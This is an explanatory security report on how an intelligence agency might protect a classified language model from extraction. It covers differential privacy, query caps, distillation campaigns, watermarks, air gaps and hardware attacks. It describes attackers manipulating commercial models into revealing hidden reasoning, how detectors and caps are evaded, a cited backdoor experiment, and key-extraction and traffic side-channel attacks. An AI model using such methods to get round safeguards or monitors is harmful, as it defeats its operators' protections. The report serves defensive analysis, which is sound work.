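Sinha and colleagues trained VaultGemma, which has 1 billion weights, on the same mixture of data as Google's Gemma 2 models. They ran the usual 50-token memorisation test on roughly a million passages from the training data and found no memorised text, even when they accepted near-matches. Every earlier Gemma model that Google trained without differential privacy had memorised some.

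The table compares VaultGemma's test scores with those of Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of about the same size, and GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not reported |
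| TriviaQA (recalling facts) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Private training reduces accuracy most on tasks that require recalling facts, as the theory predicts. Sinha and colleagues estimate that private training is about five years behind ordinary training, although VaultGemma scores well below even GPT-2 on HellaSwag. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may be due to Gemma 3's newer design rather than to privacy.

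More computing power can't always recover the accuracy lost to differential privacy. McKenna and colleagues trained models of six sizes, the largest with 778 million weights, at 18 levels of noise, and estimated how best to use a fixed amount of computing. For one large budget, the best private model had about 100 million weights, compared with about 10 billion for the best ordinary model. Past a certain point, extra computing brought almost no benefit without more data or a larger ε. They estimate that training a billion-weight model well at an ε of about 10 would take data from a billion people. No intelligence agency has a billion reports, so training a useful language model from scratch on secret files with differential privacy looks unrealistic. An agency could instead start from a public base model and apply differential privacy only when fine-tuning it.

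### Private fine-tuning

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues tested private fine-tuning on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. They trained adapters on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including some on AI and science that appeared after GPT-J's original training. They then asked the model to write articles on those subjects and used software to check each claim against the real article.

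| Version of GPT-J | Claims supported, AI articles | Claims supported, science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Private fine-tuning at ε = 16 kept less than a fifth of the improvement on AI subjects and a little over a third on science, even though that ε gives no useful formal guarantee. At ε = 8, the model did slightly worse on AI subjects than before fine-tuning, though Ramesh and colleagues say this could be chance. The model kept almost all the knowledge from its original training. Heron would probably also keep its general abilities but learn little from the reports.

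Private training also spread probability over more candidate words, and where the models lacked a fact, they wrote false statements instead of leaving it out. Five graduate students checked a sample of the AI-written articles by hand. Among the better articles, they judged 51 percent of the ordinary model's claims true, compared with 43 percent of the private model's at ε = 16. An analyst who asks Heron about a rare event might therefore get a fluent account of something that never happened.

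In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues taught GPT-2 the capitals of imaginary places, repeating some facts more often than others. With ordinary training, the model learned a fact from one copy in the dataset, repeated over 15 passes. With private training at ε = 30, it needed 60 copies. At ε = 13 or below, it did not learn even the facts with 60 copies. These thresholds are rough because there were only five facts at each level of repetition and GPT-2 is small and old. A larger dataset would probably lower them, since the noise would have less effect.

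Newer methods may lose less accuracy. *DP-SelFT* (2026) limits the noisy updates to selected parts of the model, and reports consistently better results than earlier methods with the same privacy guarantee. But any differentially private method, by definition, prevents the model from relying heavily on any single report.

Adding noise to retrieval also reduces accuracy. *ScoreShield* (2026) adds noise to the similarity scores that a search uses to rank passages. In one test with a 12-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 55.5 percent without noise to 39.4 percent at ε = 1, below the test's baseline of about 46 percent. Most of the accuracy returned at ε = 100, but the formal guarantee was then too weak to be meaningful.

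### Do weak guarantees work anyway?

Many companies use values of ε above 7, which Lowy and colleagues call "essentially vacuous" as formal guarantees. Yet such values have defeated the best known membership attacks in experiments. Lowy and colleagues attribute this to practical attackers knowing less than the formal guarantee assumes. The guarantee covers even an attacker who has every record in the dataset except the one in question. They consider a more ordinary attacker, who knows only that the dataset is a random half of some larger pool. His uncertainty about the other records acts as extra noise. For one simple mechanism and some pools of data, a formal ε of 7.5 protected against this attacker at least as well as ε = 0.1 protects against the worst-case attacker, so he could correctly guess whether a record was in the dataset at most 52.5 percent of the time.

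Weak guarantees may protect even better against attempts to recover training text. McKenna and colleagues say that ε = 1,000 gives no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, but they cite work in which even larger values stopped attackers from reconstructing training records. Reconstructing a whole report requires much more information than determining whether it was in the training data.

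*Stolen Memories* (2019) tested a white-box membership attack on privately trained models and concluded that the practical benefits of a large ε "cannot be taken for granted". The reassuring results also may not carry over to an intelligence agency. In simulations by Lowy and colleagues, the formal ε overstated the practical risk by less when the data was more varied, because outliers are easier to identify. A source's report on a secret meeting is likely to be an outlier. An insider who can already open most of the files is also much closer than an outsider to the attacker assumed in the proof.

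Fine-tuning with a large ε is probably still better than ordinary fine-tuning, because it makes known attacks harder. But the agency would then be relying on experiments, as it does with most other defences, and a better attack could succeed where the tested ones failed. Only a small ε, with a sensible privacy unit, protects against attacks that nobody has tried.

### Judging a guarantee

NIST issued its final guidelines on differential privacy in March 2025 (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). The 2023 draft describes ε of 1 or less as a conservative setting that gives strong protection in most cases. It says that many real systems use values up to 20, that the larger values don't always protect people in practice, and that researchers still disagree about how to choose ε. It also advises against comparing guarantees by ε alone. A system with ε = 2 for each paragraph may protect a source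 less than one with ε = 4 for everything the source ever reported.

The draft also advises buyers to check the software, the security of the raw data and who has access to it, as well as the numbers. Near and Darais warn that differential privacy, like cryptography, is easy to get wrong, and recommend using existing libraries instead of writing new code. The guarantee on the model offers no protection if someone steals the original reports.

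*How to DP-fy ML* warns that many academic papers don't apply differential privacy rigorously. Secrets can leak through the *tokenizer*, which splits text into tokens. If an agency built a tokenizer from its own reports, a frequent code name might become a token, and anyone with the vocabulary list could read it, however much noise was added during training. An agency can avoid this by using a public tokenizer.

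NIST writes this series for information unrelated to national security, and the guidelines mainly concern data about individuals. An agency would have to decide for itself what unit corresponds to an operation or a method of collection.

### Synthetic reports

An agency could train a generator on its real reports, have it write synthetic ones, and give those to contractors or use them to train other models. If the agency trained the generator with differential privacy and nobody consults the real reports afterwards, the guarantee also covers the synthetic reports. Engineers can then copy them and train on them as often as they like without using more of the privacy budget, a property called post-processing invariance.

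Asking an ordinary language model to rewrite real reports with the names changed gives no differential privacy guarantee. The guarantee is also lost if an analyst compares a differentially private generator's output with the real reports and keeps the most realistic examples, because her choices depend on the real data. Even when the guarantee holds, it protects only the unit used in training the generator, such as a single report, so a fact repeated in many real reports may reappear in the synthetic ones. Facts that appear only once will mostly be missing or wrong. Synthetic reports would therefore be better for teaching a model the format and vocabulary of intelligence writing than for teaching it about specific events.

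## What do limits on queries and outputs achieve?

Limits on queries and outputs make copying a whole model slow and expensive, something differential privacy doesn't prevent. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), new methods have cut the data that copiers harvest from Claude by around 90 to 99 percent. Such limits do much less against a spy who wants one fact, because he may need only a few dozen questions, and a cap low enough to stop him would also stop analysts from working.

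### Rounding and hiding the scores

The agency's imaginary ship classifier gave away its weights in four questions because it returned exact probabilities. The agency could round them first. An attacker who asked the same four questions would then calculate these weights:

| Probabilities shown | Constant | Transponder off | Called before | Shell company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To three decimal places | −2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 3.0 |
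| To two | −1.99 | 1.50 | −0.45 | 2.99 |
| To one | −2.20 | 1.79 | 0.00 | 3.04 |

Rounding to one decimal place hides the effect of an earlier visit, because 0.119 and 0.076 both become 0.1. The attacker can still estimate the effect by asking about ships that score nearer the middle of the scale. A ship with its transponder off scores 0.4, and one that has also visited before scores 0.3. Converting both scores to log-odds and subtracting gives a weight of about −0.44, close to the true −0.5.

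The agency could go further and show only "yes" for probabilities above 0.5 and "no" for the rest. With these weights, the classifier returns "yes" for exactly the ships that a shell company owns. A smuggler could learn that rule with eight queries, one for each combination of the three facts. An inspector with time to board only one ship would lose more than the smuggler, because ships at 0.378 and 0.076 would both show "no" and she couldn't tell which to board first.

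Hiding the probabilities doesn't rule out membership inference either. Vassilev and colleagues note that researchers have designed attacks that need only the final label. In one common version, the attacker submits many slightly altered copies of a record and counts how often the label stays the same, since the label tends to change less easily for records the model trained on. This takes many more queries than reading a probability.

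A chat window hides a language model's scores entirely, which blocks last-layer recovery and the membership tests that rely on scores. But an attacker can still estimate a large probability by counting. If Heron picks its words at random according to their probabilities, an accomplice can ask where the source works 100 times and see how often it answers "customs". The standard error of a share p after n answers is

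√(p(1 − p) / n)

so for a true share of 40 percent, 100 answers give an error of about 5 points. The agency can prevent the counting by making Heron always choose its likeliest word. The accomplice then learns only which department comes first, though that may be all he wanted.

Random noise on the scores has a similar weakness because an attacker can average it out. Averaging 100 answers to the same question reduces noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.01, while an honest user who asks once gets the full error. The software could store the noise and reuse it whenever the question is repeated, but the attacker can then reword the question.

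### Hiding the reasoning

Copiers particularly want a model's reasoning trace, so OpenAI and Anthropic hide it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes how OpenAI encrypts the trace and gives it to the customer's software, which sends it back with each request so OpenAI doesn't have to store it. In July 2026 OpenAI caught people trying to get around this. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that they manipulated the model into reproducing the hidden text in a form they could read, rather than breaking the encryption. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports a peak of 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users over two days. OpenAI hasn't said how many succeeded.

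OpenAI then blocked users from replaying someone else's encrypted reasoning, and added checks on text as the model streams it out. For the GPT-6.2 models, released in November, IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* reports that OpenAI trained the models to refuse requests for their reasoning and put classifiers on inputs and outputs. The interface also ties each reasoning trace to the conversation that produced it, and discards the trace if anyone edits an earlier message.

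To test these changes, OpenAI had six other models launch automated attacks that adapted to the target's responses. Attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). No outsider has repeated the test. If the 0.9 percent applied to each attempt independently, 200 attempts would have an 84 percent chance of at least one success. The changes may therefore fail to stop a spy who needs only one trace, even though they would make it hard for a company to collect the millions it needs.

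It is less clear how much hiding the reasoning hurts a copier. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a study that trained two versions of a student model on coding and defensive security tasks. One version learned from the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other from what a customer sees, including summaries of that reasoning. OKDiario reports that the first version usually did better after a first round of training. After a second round, it did better only when it could use the most computing power OpenAI tested, and did worse with less. OpenAI says the results suggest that hiding the exact reasoning can limit the spread of hacking skills. The results also suggest that a copier can do quite well without the exact reasoning.

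Hiding a model's reasoning takes away one way for legitimate users to check its work. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the reasoning text and need it to supervise automated agents, because it often gives the first sign that an agent is going wrong. An agency could answer part of this objection by showing the reasoning to a supervisor but not to the person who asked the question. The agency would also need to check which protections its own copy of the model has. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI was still extending its protections to models that partner companies host, and the Pentagon has used at least one commercial model through a contractor's software.

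### Detecting a copier

In 2019 researchers in Finland published PRADA, an early detector of model extraction. It measures the distance between each image a user submits and the most similar image that user submitted before. For ordinary images, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. An attacker who makes new images by slightly altering old ones produces a different pattern, and PRADA raises an alarm when the distances differ too much from the curve. The attacker can avoid the alarm by adding ordinary images until the distances look normal, but this requires extra queries. Someone distilling a language model doesn't need artificial inputs, because ordinary questions produce useful training material.

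Companies therefore look for patterns across many accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning completely. The prompt looks harmless on its own but suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and synchronized their requests. NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for usage out of proportion to the subscription.

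The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that by October Anthropic had added bans, usage caps, charges for blocked queries and a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports Anthropic's claim that copiers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer tokens of reasoning, and that fewer than 0.1 percent of the classifier's judgements on innocent traffic are false alarms. These are Anthropic's own early figures, and it can presumably count only the copiers it recognises. They also don't show how many final answers copiers still collect.

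Copiers have adapted to every earlier measure. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security. NSA, CISA and FBI describe software that switches to another supplier when one blocks it. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that distillation is hard to halt entirely, because no limit on a copier's own queries can stop the trade in other people's conversations. Vassilev and colleagues warn that a determined attacker with enough resources can get around both query limits and systems that detect suspicious queries.

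The three agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, so that the answers make worse training material. They add that copiers already run quality checks to catch such countermeasures. Altering answers would be dangerous for an intelligence agency, whatever its value to a company, because an analyst mistaken for a copier would get a slightly wrong answer about a real ship or person without warning. It would be safer to block the question openly and have somebody call her.

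Wang and Luan mention a more drastic option, citing an experiment in which planting a backdoor in a model made the model harder to extract. This is hard to recommend for a classified system, because a backdoor would create the kind of hidden weakness that the Sandia researchers warned about.

### Two hundred questions a day

Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax. Suppose the agency caps every user at 200 questions a day, and an accomplice uses the full allowance on 250 working days a year. He would need

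13,000,000 / (200 × 250) = 260 years

to send as many. The table repeats the calculation for other campaigns and for some attacks on individual records. The Gemini figure comes from The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

| Task | Questions | Time at 200 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Match MiniMax's campaign against Claude | Over 13 million | 260 years |
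| Match DeepSeek's campaign against Claude, as reported in February | Over 150,000 | 3 years |
| Match one campaign against Google's Gemini | Over 100,000 | 2 years |
| Draw most of a Harry Potter novel out of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 480 | 3 days |
| Test whether a document is in the store, by Naseh's method | 30 | Part of a morning |
| Test 20 versions of a planted memo, once each | 20 | Part of a morning |
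| Copy the ship classifier | 4 | A minute |

The cap stops one person from copying a frontier model, though perhaps not a narrow fine-tune like Heron's. Ten people working together could match DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in 75 working days, and an intruder with 50 stolen accounts could do it in 15.

A query cap does almost nothing against the attacks in the lower half of the table, because they need little information. Someone copying the model has to learn how it responds to questions of every kind, but the officer in the harbour case wants only a yes or no about one memo, or the name of one department out of perhaps a dozen. A cap of 20 questions a day would delay the end of the 30-question test until the next morning, and it would make Heron useless to most analysts.

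The agency could instead limit questions about one subject. The software might group questions by the person or document they concern, and stop an account after ten questions about the source in the customs office. The analyst responsible for that source would reach the limit first, so she would need an exemption. The accomplice could avoid the limit by spreading his questions over several months. Permission checks protect documents in the store better than any count of questions, but they don't protect a report that Heron has memorised.

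### What a classified network adds

A company running a public service has to work out who is behind its many fraudulent accounts. Anthropic did this in some cases, tracing DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers through request metadata. An agency already knows the name, clearance and assignment of everyone who logs in. If it suspends an accomplice's account, the foreign intelligence service can't open a replacement within hours. It has to recruit another cleared person or steal someone's credentials.

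The agency can also compare each question with the user's job. A system that records the question, the passages retrieved and the answer can show that somebody on the fisheries desk has asked about sources in the customs office on nine days out of ten. Agencies that run classified networks already monitor their staff for insider threats, and they could use these records in that monitoring. An insider who knows this may decide not to try to extract information through the system.

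Jack Teixeira's case shows how such monitoring can fail, because better records wouldn't have helped unless his superiors had acted on them. Monitoring also can't cover a model on a captured device.

### When ordinary work looks like an attack

An analyst who doubts one of Heron's answers will naturally ask again in different words. She may replace "customs" with "pilotage" to check whether Heron agrees with anything she suggests. An attacker does almost the same thing in attribute inference. She may also ask for the exact wording of a report so that she can quote it. A detector that examines only the questions can't tell her careful work from an attack.

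Even a good detector would raise many false alarms. Suppose 5,000 analysts each ask 50 questions a day, or 250,000 in total. If the 0.1 percent ceiling that Anthropic gives for its classifier's false-alarm rate applied to each question, up to 250 innocent questions a day would trigger an alarm. Checking them at 15 minutes each would occupy about eight people full time. With perhaps one hostile question a day across the agency, nearly every alarm would be false, and reviewers who see hundreds of false alarms tend to become careless. The agency's false-alarm rate could be much higher than Anthropic's, because few ordinary customers try to extract reasoning, which is what Anthropic's classifier looks for, while many analysts ask about sources.

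Automated agents make caps harder to set. An agent that searches files, drafts a summary and checks it might query the model 40 times for one task, so a cap of 200 queries a day would allow only five tasks. The agency would probably give agents a higher limit. If that limit were 20,000 queries a day, an accomplice who could direct an agent would match DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in eight days. The agency could count tasks instead of queries and record who ordered each one, but a single task can contain many questions, and a reviewer would have to read them all to know what the accomplice was seeking.

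### The log as a target

The log of users' questions and the model's answers is worth stealing. It shows what the agency wants to know and which sources it doubts. It also combines answers from every compartment, so the agency must protect it at least as strictly as the most secret compartment. The 5,000 analysts in the example would generate about 62 million exchanges a year, nearly five times as many as MiniMax collected. Someone who stole a year of the log could train a copy of the model without querying it or triggering any cap or detector.

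The people who maintain the log could also leak it, since Teixeira's own job was maintaining computer systems. To reduce this risk, the agency can store each compartment's records separately, encrypt them, and require two people to approve any search across all of them. It can also delete old entries, but that would make it harder to find an attacker who asks only one question a week. In most cases, reviewers could work with less than the full text. A list of the documents each answer drew on would show when a user strays outside his job, and it would be of little use for training a copy of the model.

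### Watermarks and fingerprints

A *watermark* is a hidden statistical pattern that the owner adds to a model's outputs. In one common design for text, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves in a new way at each token, and the software nudges the model towards the favoured half. About half the tokens in ordinary text will be favoured ones. If 130 of 200 are, the excess is 30, or more than four times the standard deviation of

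√(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7.1

That would happen by chance less than once in 50,000 texts. A student model trained on enough watermarked text may pick up the same preference, so the owner can look for it in a suspected copy's output.

Rewriting watermarked text weakens the pattern. Wang and Luan list swapping words, paraphrasing, and translating a passage into another language and back. They also cite attackers who used a surrogate model to work out a watermark's rules and cancel it, and a mathematical proof that one family of watermarks becomes less reliable as the number of edits grows. Someone who has collected millions of answers to copy a model can have another model paraphrase them all before training begins.

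A *fingerprint* is a secret question to which the owner has taught the model an unusual answer. Heron's engineers might train it to name a particular captain when somebody asks about a tugboat that doesn't exist. If a suspect model names the same captain, it probably came from Heron. Fingerprints work best on stolen weights, because a student distilled from Heron's answers would learn the captain's name only if one of the copier's questions happened to elicit it.

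Neither method prevents copying, and an agency would get less from them than a company does. A company can query a rival's product and take the evidence to court, but a foreign intelligence service would keep its copy on its own secret network, where the agency could never query it. Watermarks might be more useful for tracing leaks. If the software used a different key for each analyst, an answer posted in a chat group could lead investigators to the account that received it, unless the leaker had reworded it.

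## What do isolation and hardware protection add?

Isolation prevents most outsiders from querying a classified model, and it makes a file as large as the model's weights hard to remove. It does little to stop an accomplice with an account, because the network gives account holders access to the model's answers. Hardware protection guards the weights against technicians who run the machines but shouldn't read the data on them. It is weaker against someone who can take a machine apart. In 2025, university researchers extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD server processors using less than $1,000 of equipment.

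### Air gaps and guarded crossings

An *air gap* is the absence of any connection between one network and another, usually the internet. People also use the term loosely for the large American classified networks, whose traffic may cross the same long-distance cables as everyone else's. Encryption devices at each end make that traffic unreadable in transit. In either case, a foreign officer can't query Heron from home. He needs an accomplice inside, a break-in or a captured device. He could also record encrypted traffic in the hope of decrypting it years later. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports a warning from the National Security Agency (NSA) that adversaries already do this.

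Some data has to cross the gap. Heron needs news reports, software patches and new versions of its base model, and an allied navy may need its summaries. Agencies send this data through *cross-domain solutions*, which are guarded transfer points between networks of different classification. For traffic going up to the more secret network, engineers can use a *data diode*, an optical fibre with a light source on the lower side and only a light sensor on the upper side. Malicious software might get in through the diode, but it can't send anything back the same way. For traffic going down, a guard checks each file's format and classification markings, strips hidden content and searches for forbidden terms. A human reviewer may also have to approve the release.

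The downward guard is mainly meant to stop insiders. It works best on messages with a fixed form, such as a ship's position and speed, because it can reject anything that isn't a number in the permitted range. Even then, an insider who controls the last two digits of a position can hide a number from 0 to 99 in every message. Free text is much harder to check. If Heron paraphrases a secret report in an unmarked summary, the guard has to detect the secret in new words, and the output filter that Liu and colleagues tested did badly at that.

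People also carry data across air gaps. In 2008, a flash drive plugged into a military laptop in the Middle East spread malicious software onto classified networks, according to *Defending a New Domain* (2010) by William Lynn, then the US deputy defense secretary.

Model files can carry malicious code. Smith and Ingram (2025), who work at Sandia, report in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that more than 100 malicious models were found in early 2024 on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The models used a file format that can run code when the file is loaded. Smith and Ingram recommend checking each model's digital signature and testing the model in isolation before use. They also describe a fake software package from late 2022 that sent usernames and system files to the attacker. On an air-gapped network, the package could not have sent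 that data out, though it could still have tampered with a model.

Isolated networks also run much of the same software as the internet, with the same flaws. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that the NSA's internal classified network went down in November 2026 while staff were urgently patching PHP, a programming language that about 70 percent of websites use. Matishak (2026), in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*, reports three days of disruption and says officials denied any cyberattack. Until staff transfer a patch to the isolated network and get it working, an intruder already inside can exploit the flaw.

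### Senator Warner's statement

In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner said that an AI model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours", attributing the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command. The model was Anthropic's Mythos, to which the company restricts access because it is so good at finding software flaws. Warner was speaking at a hearing on 11 June (Senate Banking Committee, *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks*, 2026).

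An unnamed official gave a milder account in the Associated Press article *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official said that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours when Anthropic and the intelligence agencies tested it together, but that this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time. An attacker who finds a flaw still has to work out how to exploit it, and may fail.

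Warner's account also calls for caution because he was retelling a private briefing, and the NSA declined to comment. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reports that Shashank Joshi, The Economist's defence editor, stood by his quotation of Warner but said it had lost crucial context as it spread online. The exercise was an authorised drill, not an outside intrusion, as Constantin (2026) also notes in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*. The Swedish outlet Omni's *AI hittade svagheter i USA:s mest skyddade it-system* cites New York Times sources who also played down the claim and described controlled tests in a confined environment. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026) repeats the Associated Press account, so it isn't separate confirmation.

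None of these reports describes Mythos crossing an air gap from the internet. If the testers started it inside the network, perhaps with an ordinary account, the result is evidence about the network's internal security controls, not its air gap. That would still matter for Heron, because an intruder who got a similar model onto Heron's network might reach the server that stores the weights in hours instead of weeks. Keeping Mythos itself away from attackers may not prevent this. More than 100 security experts wrote to the government that Mythos is "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", the Associated Press reports. They were asking for access to be restored, which gave them a reason to play down the danger, but many of them regularly use rival models for the same work.

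### How long it takes to steal the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), published by the American research institute RAND, defines five security levels for judging how well an organisation protects its model weights. Each level is based on the attacker it should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
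| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state cyber agency, routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Most capable states, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

A sequel, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), applies the same scale to the know-how behind AI models. For the top two levels, it lists isolated compartmented facilities, shielding against electronic emissions and government-standard vetting of staff, and warns that companies may need government help to reach those levels. An intelligence agency already has much of this, but it is also the kind of target against which a foreign state would mount a level 5 operation.

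One protection uses the size of the weights against the thief. The agency limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold them, a measure Anthropic announced for its own models in May 2025. A model with a trillion weights at 16 bits each takes up 2 terabytes. Over a link that carries one million bits a second, copying it out takes

(10¹² × 16) / 10⁶ = 16,000,000 seconds ≈ 185 days

A thief who used only a tenth of the link to avoid notice would need about five years. The limit needn't interfere with ordinary work. If 5,000 analysts each get 50 answers a day of 4,000 characters, the answers total 8 billion bits a day, or about 280,000 bits a second averaged over eight hours.

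But other files on the network are much smaller than the full model. The table assumes an adapter with 0.4 percent as many weights as the model, and a log of 62 million exchanges of 4,000 characters each.

| What leaves | Size | Time at one million bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Trillion-weight model at 16 bits | 2 terabytes | 185 days |
| The same model compressed to 4 bits per weight | 500 gigabytes | 46 days |
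| A year of questions and answers | 248 gigabytes | 23 days |
| Adapter | 8 gigabytes | 18 hours |
| 50,000 smuggling reports as plain text | 200 megabytes | 27 minutes |
| One page of text | 3 kilobytes | 0.02 seconds |
| Which of 12 departments the source works in | 4 bits | 4 millionths of a second |

So the limit best protects the base model, which a foreign service can partly replace by distilling or buying the public version. If the agency trained Heron with an adapter, an attacker could copy out over a weekend everything the agency added to the weights.

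No limit can be low enough to stop the last item, because the word "customs" arrives inside an ordinary answer that the link exists to carry. An accomplice needs no spare capacity on the link and can leave with the word in his head. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make the same point about research know-how, which is compact enough to leak through conversations and visible screens.

The limit also applies only to the link it is on. Someone could carry the weights out on a pocket-sized 2-terabyte drive, so the agency also has to encrypt the weight file on disk, control removable drives, and prevent any single administrator from using the decryption key alone.

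### Processors that hide data from their operators

Encryption on disk stops helping when the model runs, because the processor has to decrypt the weights to use them. In a *trusted execution environment*, the processor keeps a program's data encrypted in the computer's memory and decrypts it only inside the chip. Intel, AMD and Nvidia all sell versions. An agency could use one to run Heron on a contractor's cloud as follows:

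1. The agency sends the contractor the weights as an encrypted file.
2. The processor loads the software that will run Heron and computes a *hash*, a short number that changes if anyone alters the software.
3. It signs the hash with a secret key that the chip's maker has certified. This step is called *attestation*.
4. A server at the agency checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved software. If both are right, it sends the key to the weights.
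5. The processor decrypts the weights internally and encrypts whatever it writes to memory.

A cloud company administrator who copies the memory would then get only encrypted data. A commercial vendor could use the same arrangement to keep its base model's weights from the agency's staff. These protections don't stop a user from extracting secrets by asking questions, because attestation proves which software is running but not that the software keeps secrets. The approved Heron could still recite a memorised report while running in encrypted isolation.

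Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2025) attacked these protections in *TEE.fail*. They fitted a small circuit board, called an *interposer*, between a server and its DDR5 memory, the current standard, and recorded the encrypted data passing through. The encryption was deterministic, so the same value written to the same address always produced the same ciphertext. The attackers couldn't read a value directly, but they could see when it recurred. By watching for repeats while the processor computed a signature, they worked out the secret number k used for it.

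A signature of this type consists of two public numbers, r and s. Anyone who also knows k and the hash h of the signed message can calculate the permanent private key d:

d = (s × k − h) / r

With toy values s = 6, k = 5, h = 9 and r = 3, the private key is 7. Real signatures use numbers of about 77 digits and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, but the step is the same. With an Intel attestation key, the team could forge proof that an unprotected machine was protected. In the Heron example, the agency's server would then send the decryption key for the weights to a machine that anyone could read. The forgery also undermined Nvidia's protection for AI chips, which relies partly on the main processor's attestation.

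Earlier that autumn, several of the same researchers had published WireTap, which obtained an Intel attestation key by recording encrypted traffic to the older DDR4 memory. A separate group attacked DDR4 with Battering RAM, a board costing about $50 that redirects the processor's reads and writes to the wrong addresses.

Intel and AMD replied that their products don't promise to stop physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it didn't plan a fix. Nvidia said physical controls can reduce the risk. These responses are reasonable for a guarded government data centre, where an attacker would have to get an interposer past security and into a server. They are less satisfying for a rented cloud, where the operator's staff can open the server, because customers buy this protection so that they don't have to trust the operator.

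### Reading the traffic

An eavesdropper can sometimes learn what a user is asking about without breaking the encryption. A chat service sends its answer in small pieces as the model generates them, and encryption hides the words but not the size of each packet or the time between packets.

Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) used these patterns in *Whisper Leak*. They recorded encrypted answers from 28 commercial models and trained classifiers to distinguish questions about the legality of money laundering from questions on other subjects. Even with 10,000 ordinary conversations for every one on the target topic, the classifiers for many of the models found between 5 and 20 percent of the target conversations with no false positives. This is unusual because searches for rare targets normally produce mostly false alarms. But the eavesdropper must choose the topic in advance and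 train on traffic from the same model, and learns only the topic of a conversation, not its text.

An earlier attack did recover text. In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues worked out the length of each token from packet sizes and had a language model guess the words. They reconstructed 29 percent of the answers accurately and inferred the topic of 55 percent.

On a classified network, what an eavesdropper can learn depends heavily on where he is. Someone tapping a cable between two bases sees many users' traffic mixed together, and the encryption devices can pad it to a constant rate to hide any pattern. An intruder inside the network, or a curious administrator, may see each analyst's conversation separately. Either could learn that the naval desk had begun asking about one port, which might be enough to warn the smugglers there. Training the classifier would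 require examples from Heron, which an accomplice with an account could supply by asking known questions at known times.

McDonald and Bar Or tested three remedies: padding packets with random text, sending several tokens together, and inserting dummy packets. All three weakened the attack but did not stop it. OpenAI, Microsoft and others have since added random padding to their services. An agency could also send each answer only once it is complete, which removes the timing gaps but leaves the total length visible and makes the analyst wait.

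### Captured drones and sensors

A captured device gives the attacker unlimited time with the hardware. Chips give off faint electromagnetic signals that vary with the calculation they are running. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) exploited this in *TPUXtract*, an attack on Google's Edge TPU, a small chip for running neural networks in cameras and similar devices. They used a probe near the chip to record its emissions while it ran a network. Then, one layer at a time, they compared the recording with the signals that each plausible type and size of layer would produce, and kept the best match. They recovered the layers' types and sizes with 99.91 percent accuracy.

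The attack recovers the network's design but not its weights. The design is still useful to a captor, because most mathematical attacks on small networks assume it is known, and Coqueret and colleagues have used emissions to help recover weights too. He can also train a surrogate with the same design on the device's outputs. The result may not apply to every military device. Kurian and colleagues could study a chip that anyone can buy, but a captor would have less to compare his recordings with if the device used a custom chip inside a shielded case.

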